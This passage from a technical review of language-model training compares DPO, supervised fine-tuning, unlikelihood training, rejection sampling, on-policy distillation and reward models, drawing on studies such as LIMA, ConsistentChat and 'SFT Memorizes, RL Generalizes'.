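These experiments show that DPO can make a model more likely to do something its training pairs never favoured, though the models were refusing less often rather than going off-topic. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat, because DPO usually improves chatbots there. The squeezing effect described earlier also suggests that the lost probability tends to go to whichever answer was already most likely, which for most chatbots would be on topic. Displacement may be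 riskier in maths because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, few responses to a maths problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct one can easily go to a wrong one.

### Formatting tokens that both answers share

Preferred and rejected answers usually contain the same special tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that including these tokens in the DPO loss could make Llama 3 repeat the end of its answers or stop abruptly. Meta's researchers suspected that the loss was raising the probability of a token in the preferred answer while lowering the probability of the same token in the rejected one.

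Preference training may change the probability of the token that ends a message more after rejected answers than after preferred ones. Suppose a model gives this token a probability of 0.9 after both answers. Raising it to 1 after the preferred answer adds only 0.11 to the difference in log probabilities, while halving it after the rejected answer adds 0.69. Training can therefore reduce the loss much more by making the model less likely to stop after the rejected answer. If both answers end in similar ways, the model may also become less likely to stop after good answers, and repeat itself. If training instead pushed harder to raise the token's probability, the model could stop too soon.

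Meta removed the formatting tokens of both answers from the DPO loss. It also added an SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the formatting and keep that answer's probability from falling. In the example of the displaced answer, the SFT loss would add 0.06 for the intended result and 0.24 for the displaced one. The total losses would be 0.41 and 0.58, so training would favour the intended result. But displacement could still lower the loss, because the total before training would be 0.83.

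Meta's researchers said these changes made training more stable, but did not report how often answers repeated or stopped early before or after them. They also discarded pairs of similar quality, training only on those in which people had judged one answer "better" or "significantly better". This may also have reduced displacement, though the model can represent two answers similarly even when they differ in quality.

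*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) later tested DPO with an added SFT loss. The added loss largely stopped preferred answers from becoming less probable, but the model still got worse at tasks that its training didn't target. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison by Li, in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after a statistical correction for testing so many.

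## Whether supervised methods can do the same job

Several of the repairs described so far used no comparisons. Ghost Attention stopped Llama 2-Chat from forgetting instructions, and a small share of multilingual demonstrations nearly stopped Command R from replying in English to prompts in other languages. Sharma and colleagues also traced much of the apparent gain from preference training to better teachers. Developers can also improve SFT with better demonstrations, add explicit bad examples, or train a model on its own best answers. Some of these methods rely on people's judgements of the model's answers, which makes them hard to separate from preference training.

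### Better demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, a few good examples should be enough for the later training, so they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations. They selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit for quality and variety, wrote 200 themselves in the style of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

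People compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model trained with RLHF), 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. The chatbots were built on different base models, so these results don't isolate the effect of preference training. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent, but found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

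The 1,000 demonstrations contained no conversations, and LIMA was much less reliable over several turns. In one test, it wrote about going back in time to see Neil Armstrong take the first step on the Moon. When the user asked it to describe the landing, it wrote that Buzz Aldrin stepped out first. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version with 30 added conversations, writing ten themselves and adapting the rest from Stack Exchange comments. They held ten live conversations with each version, starting from the same prompts.

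| Training data | Replies that failed | Excellent replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single answers | 15 of 42 | 45.2 |
| The same, plus 30 conversations | 1 of 46 | 76.1 |

The new version was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three. The test was small and the researchers graded the replies themselves, but the improvement is probably too large to be chance. The new version could still go off topic, as when it titled a story about a trip to ancient Egypt "Ancient Astronauts", although the story had no aliens.

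Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial chatbots, because "an unlucky sample during decoding" can produce a weak answer. Their main tests used one answer per prompt, so they don't show how often this inconsistency between samples occurred.

Planning whole conversations can also help. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chatbot first write all the user's questions for a conversation, following one of nine patterns, such as moving from diagnosing a problem to solving it. The chatbot then wrote all the replies in one pass, so that early replies could take later questions into account. This produced about 15,000 conversations.

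The researchers fine-tuned three base models on this data, and on about 15,000 conversations from each of four existing datasets. Two large chatbots then scored each model's replies from 0 to 10 on how well they fitted the earlier conversation, the model's assigned role and the topic.

| SFT data | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.87 | 3.42 |
| LmsysChat | 6.09 | 5.48 | 5.50 |
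| ChatAlpaca | 6.66 | 6.64 | 5.81 |
| UltraChat | 7.01 | 6.67 | 6.19 |
| ShareGPT | 7.10 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| ConsistentChat | 7.32 | 6.93 | 6.65 |

ConsistentChat did best with all three models, but its lead over the next-best dataset was only 3–5%. The 20–30% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract fits only the comparison with LmsysChat, the weakest dataset. A Qwen model both wrote ConsistentChat and served as one of the judges, which may have raised the dataset's scores. The other judge, a Llama model, still ranked ConsistentChat first in five of six comparisons.

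Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.63, so training on the planned conversations did not match the company's full training process. That process also used much more data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of preference training in particular.

A second experiment gives better evidence that SFT models copy inconsistency. Chen and colleagues sorted ShareGPT, a set of user-shared ChatGPT and GPT-4 conversations, by consistency. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.70 after training on the most consistent conversations, 6.55 after training on a random selection and 5.33 after training on the least consistent. Compared with the random selection, the least consistent conversations lowered the score much more than the most consistent ones raised it.

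A chatbot trained on ShareGPT imitates chatbots that learned from preference comparisons, even though it isn't trained on comparisons itself. When SFT on such data works well, the teacher's preference training may be part of the reason.

### Penalising bad examples directly

ORPO penalises a rejected answer relative to a preferred one. Unlikelihood training, an older method, penalises bad text without needing a better answer to the same prompt. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to chatbots. The loss is

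loss = SFT loss + α × Σ w(c) × [−log(1 − p(c))]

where p(c) is the model's probability of writing an unwanted token c, w(c) is the weight on that token, and α sets the strength of the whole penalty. With a weight of 1, a token with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.92 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The penalty therefore falls mostly on mistakes the model is likely to make.

To reduce repetition, Li and colleagues had the model write its own replies, and a program marked every token in a repeated run of words. On a test of long answers to questions, the share of repeated runs fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers. People also preferred the new answers. The training was on-policy but needed no human judgements.

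Contradictions are harder for a program to detect, so the researchers used the labelled pairs of statements that Welleck and colleagues had built from Persona-Chat. They trained the model normally on compatible pairs and penalised it for contradictory ones. They then tested whether the model gave a compatible reply a higher probability than a contradictory one.

| Compatible reply | After one statement, SFT (%) | After one statement, with penalty (%) | After a conversation, SFT (%) | After a conversation, with penalty (%) |
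|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18 | 78 | 36.8 | 69.8 |
| Implied by an earlier statement | 41 | 85 | 66.5 | 89.0 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the SFT model often gave contradictions a higher probability than consistent replies. Li and colleagues think this is partly because a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the statement it contradicts. After a speaker said they did not like running, the SFT model gave "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running". The penalty reversed this ranking, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

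These scores compare the probabilities of ready-made replies. Li and colleagues did not test whether the model contradicted itself less when talking to people. The method also needed about 110,000 contradictory pairs for training, so it replaces preference comparisons with another kind of labelled data.

A model can't learn much from treating answers as bad examples when nobody has judged them to be bad. Another method, SPIN, treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that one version of SPIN is equivalent on average to ordinary SFT. Lowering the probabilities of all the model's own answers equally has no average effect, because the probabilities must add up to one. Li and colleagues' repetition penalty avoids this problem by penalizing only the repeated words.

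### Training on selected or edited answers

Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, applies the ordinary SFT loss to the best of several answers the model has written. Suppose a model goes off-topic 3% of the time, and for each prompt people choose between two of its answers. If exactly one is off-topic, they pick the other 88% of the time. The chosen answers are then off-topic at a rate of

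0.03² + 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × 0.12 = 0.8%

A model that learns to copy the chosen answers perfectly will also go off-topic 0.8% of the time. A second round cuts the rate to about 0.2%, and a third to 0.05%. SFT tends to reproduce its data, which preserved the bad demonstrations in the earlier example but reduces off-topic answers here, because the model is trained only on the chosen answers. This is still preference training, because people's comparisons determine which answers the model imitates.

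Another option is to have people edit the model's own outputs and train it on the results over several rounds. In Patel's interview, Schulman thought outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT this way using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, though it would have taken considerable work. He didn't think one round of training on human-written answers would be enough, because a model has difficulty fitting text that it might not be able to produce itself.

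Schulman said this process "looks a bit more like RL", and it shares RLHF's main features. People respond to mistakes the model actually makes, the training text is mostly the model's own, and each round starts from a better model. If the chatbot drifts into rocket chemistry while answering the moon prompt, an editor can keep the good opening and bring the answer back to the astronauts. The edit also implies a comparison, since the editor preferred the new version. But SFT on the edited version doesn't directly penalise the deleted text, and without a reward model, people have to read every answer.

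Schulman's view comes from building ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, so it isn't the result of an experiment. Mu and colleagues provide experimental evidence for a related method, weighted SFT, which gives more weight to attempts from successful conversations. The scores below are average accuracy on six tests, with up to five attempts per question.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
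|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chatbot | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary multi-turn SFT | 54.9 | 50.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 56.1 |
| Weighted SFT | 60.5 | 55.6 |

Weighted SFT performed about as well as reinforcement learning and much better than ordinary SFT. Some of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, because a model told that its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong can simply try another option. Mu and colleagues found examples of such blind guessing.

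Mu and colleagues' method is also limited because it samples answers once, from a fixed model, so it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in those samples. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit. Collecting new samples partway through training brought a modest further improvement. They designed the method for short tasks with clear right answers and left human preferences and open-ended conversation to future work.

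### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Usually, the student learns from text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student has written "A giant rocket ship" and gives "museum" a probability of 0.1 as the next word, while the teacher gives it 0.001. If training minimises reverse KL, the student receives a penalty of log(0.1 / 0.001), or about 4.6, whenever it writes "museum" there. Because the penalty applies to a specific word and follows text that the student wrote itself, it addresses both the lack of a separate penalty for bad answers and the build-up of errors, without preference comparisons.

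On-policy distillation could help OpenThinker3-1.5B with looping by training it on how its teacher, QwQ-32B, would continue text that has already started to loop. The teacher's own text rarely contained loops. The method still depends on having a good teacher, and a teacher that learned from preference comparisons passes on their effects.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give indirect evidence in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that training data should resemble a model's own text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct maths answers from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through reinforcement learning. The copy's answers led to better results on tests outside maths. A mixture with 70% from the copy and 30% from the stronger model worked better still, so some variety helped too. This was ordinary SFT on stored answers, so it doesn't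 directly test on-policy distillation.

### Whether SFT only memorises

Another objection to SFT is that it teaches models to repeat what they saw in training even when the instructions change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. In a card game, the model had to make 24 by doing arithmetic on the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 under the rules in the training prompt, but as 11, 12 and 13 under those in the test prompt. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested on directions such as "left".

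After an initial round of SFT, the researchers continued with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the success rate in the card game under the new rules and the share of correct steps in navigation.

| Task | Starting model (%) | More SFT (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
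| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while more SFT lowered them all. The navigation score probably collapsed because the model kept giving compass directions when the prompt required left and right. This is close to off-topic output, since the response doesn't follow the current prompt.

The same study also shows that SFT can fix off-topic output. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT in the card game, the base model wrote "long, tangential, and unstructured responses". The checking program couldn't find an answer to score in them, so reinforcement learning never improved the model. Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a model that had been through too much SFT.

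Later studies dispute that memorising is inherent to SFT. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute memorising to training prompts that never vary. If every prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can fit its demonstrations perfectly without using the rule. With varied prompts and demonstrations that included written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on the data, the training settings and the base model's capability, and notes that many earlier comparisons used small or early models. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that process images, but tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

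Hou and colleagues point to the amount of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight answers to each maths question, while SFT usually trains on one. They gave SFT increasing numbers of answers per question and compared the results on general reasoning tests, where reinforcement learning had raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8.

| SFT data | Examples | General reasoning compared with reinforcement learning |
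|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct answers as in reinforcement learning | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many answers in total, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from the stronger model | About 138,000 | Better |

Adding 98,000 wrong answers to the training data helped, perhaps because many contained correct steps before the mistake. Adding off-topic answers is unlikely to help, because an answer about beekeeping contains no useful steps towards explaining the moon landing, and the model would learn to write more answers like it.

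The best SFT data also came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can teach a model behavior first learned through reinforcement learning, but not that SFT alone could have produced that behavior.

All this evidence, like Mu and colleagues' results, comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as puzzles, navigation and maths. A program can identify correct answers to a maths problem with little computation, so SFT and reinforcement learning can use the same reliable feedback. No simple program can check whether an explanation for a six-year-old stays on topic. In chat, a person or an AI judge usually has to select the good answers, so SFT still needs the judgements it was supposed to make unnecessary. The advantage that Chu and colleagues found for reinforcement learning may not carry over to chat either, because a reward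 model is easier to exploit than a program that checks sums.

### What a reward model adds

Summarisation is closer to chat, since a post can have many good summaries. Swamy and colleagues used it to study why training on newly generated answers tends to work better than training on fixed pairs. Both approaches use comparisons, but DPO on fixed pairs resembles supervised learning because it fits the model to stored data without generating new answers.

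In theory, the extra steps in RLHF should be unnecessary. All the information about human preferences comes from the comparisons, and neither training a reward model on them nor having the chatbot write new answers can add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same preferences and training reaches the optimum.

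In their experiments, however, DPO worked clearly better on summaries newly written by the model than on a fixed set of human comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO in every case so that only the data differed. To produce the new data, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them. DPO then used the best and worst. The new data also improved a model that had already been through DPO on the fixed set, even though it involved no new human feedback.

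Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Training for longer on the fixed pairs didn't close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh answers made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that more samples make training easier. When they restricted the comparisons to the SFT model's own summaries, training that model on fresh answers did only about as well as training it on the fixed pairs. But fresh answers still improved a model already trained on those pairs.

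They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what people like, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that rule. DPO on fixed pairs has to search directly for a model that writes good summaries, among many more possibilities. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the summariser picked its best summaries nearly as well as reward models of the same size as the summariser.

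If Swamy and colleagues are right, a reward model should help most with failures that are easy to recognise but hard to avoid when writing. As explained earlier, this description fits off-topic output better than it fits made-up facts. They didn't measure either failure, and they say it is hard to rule out the other explanations completely.
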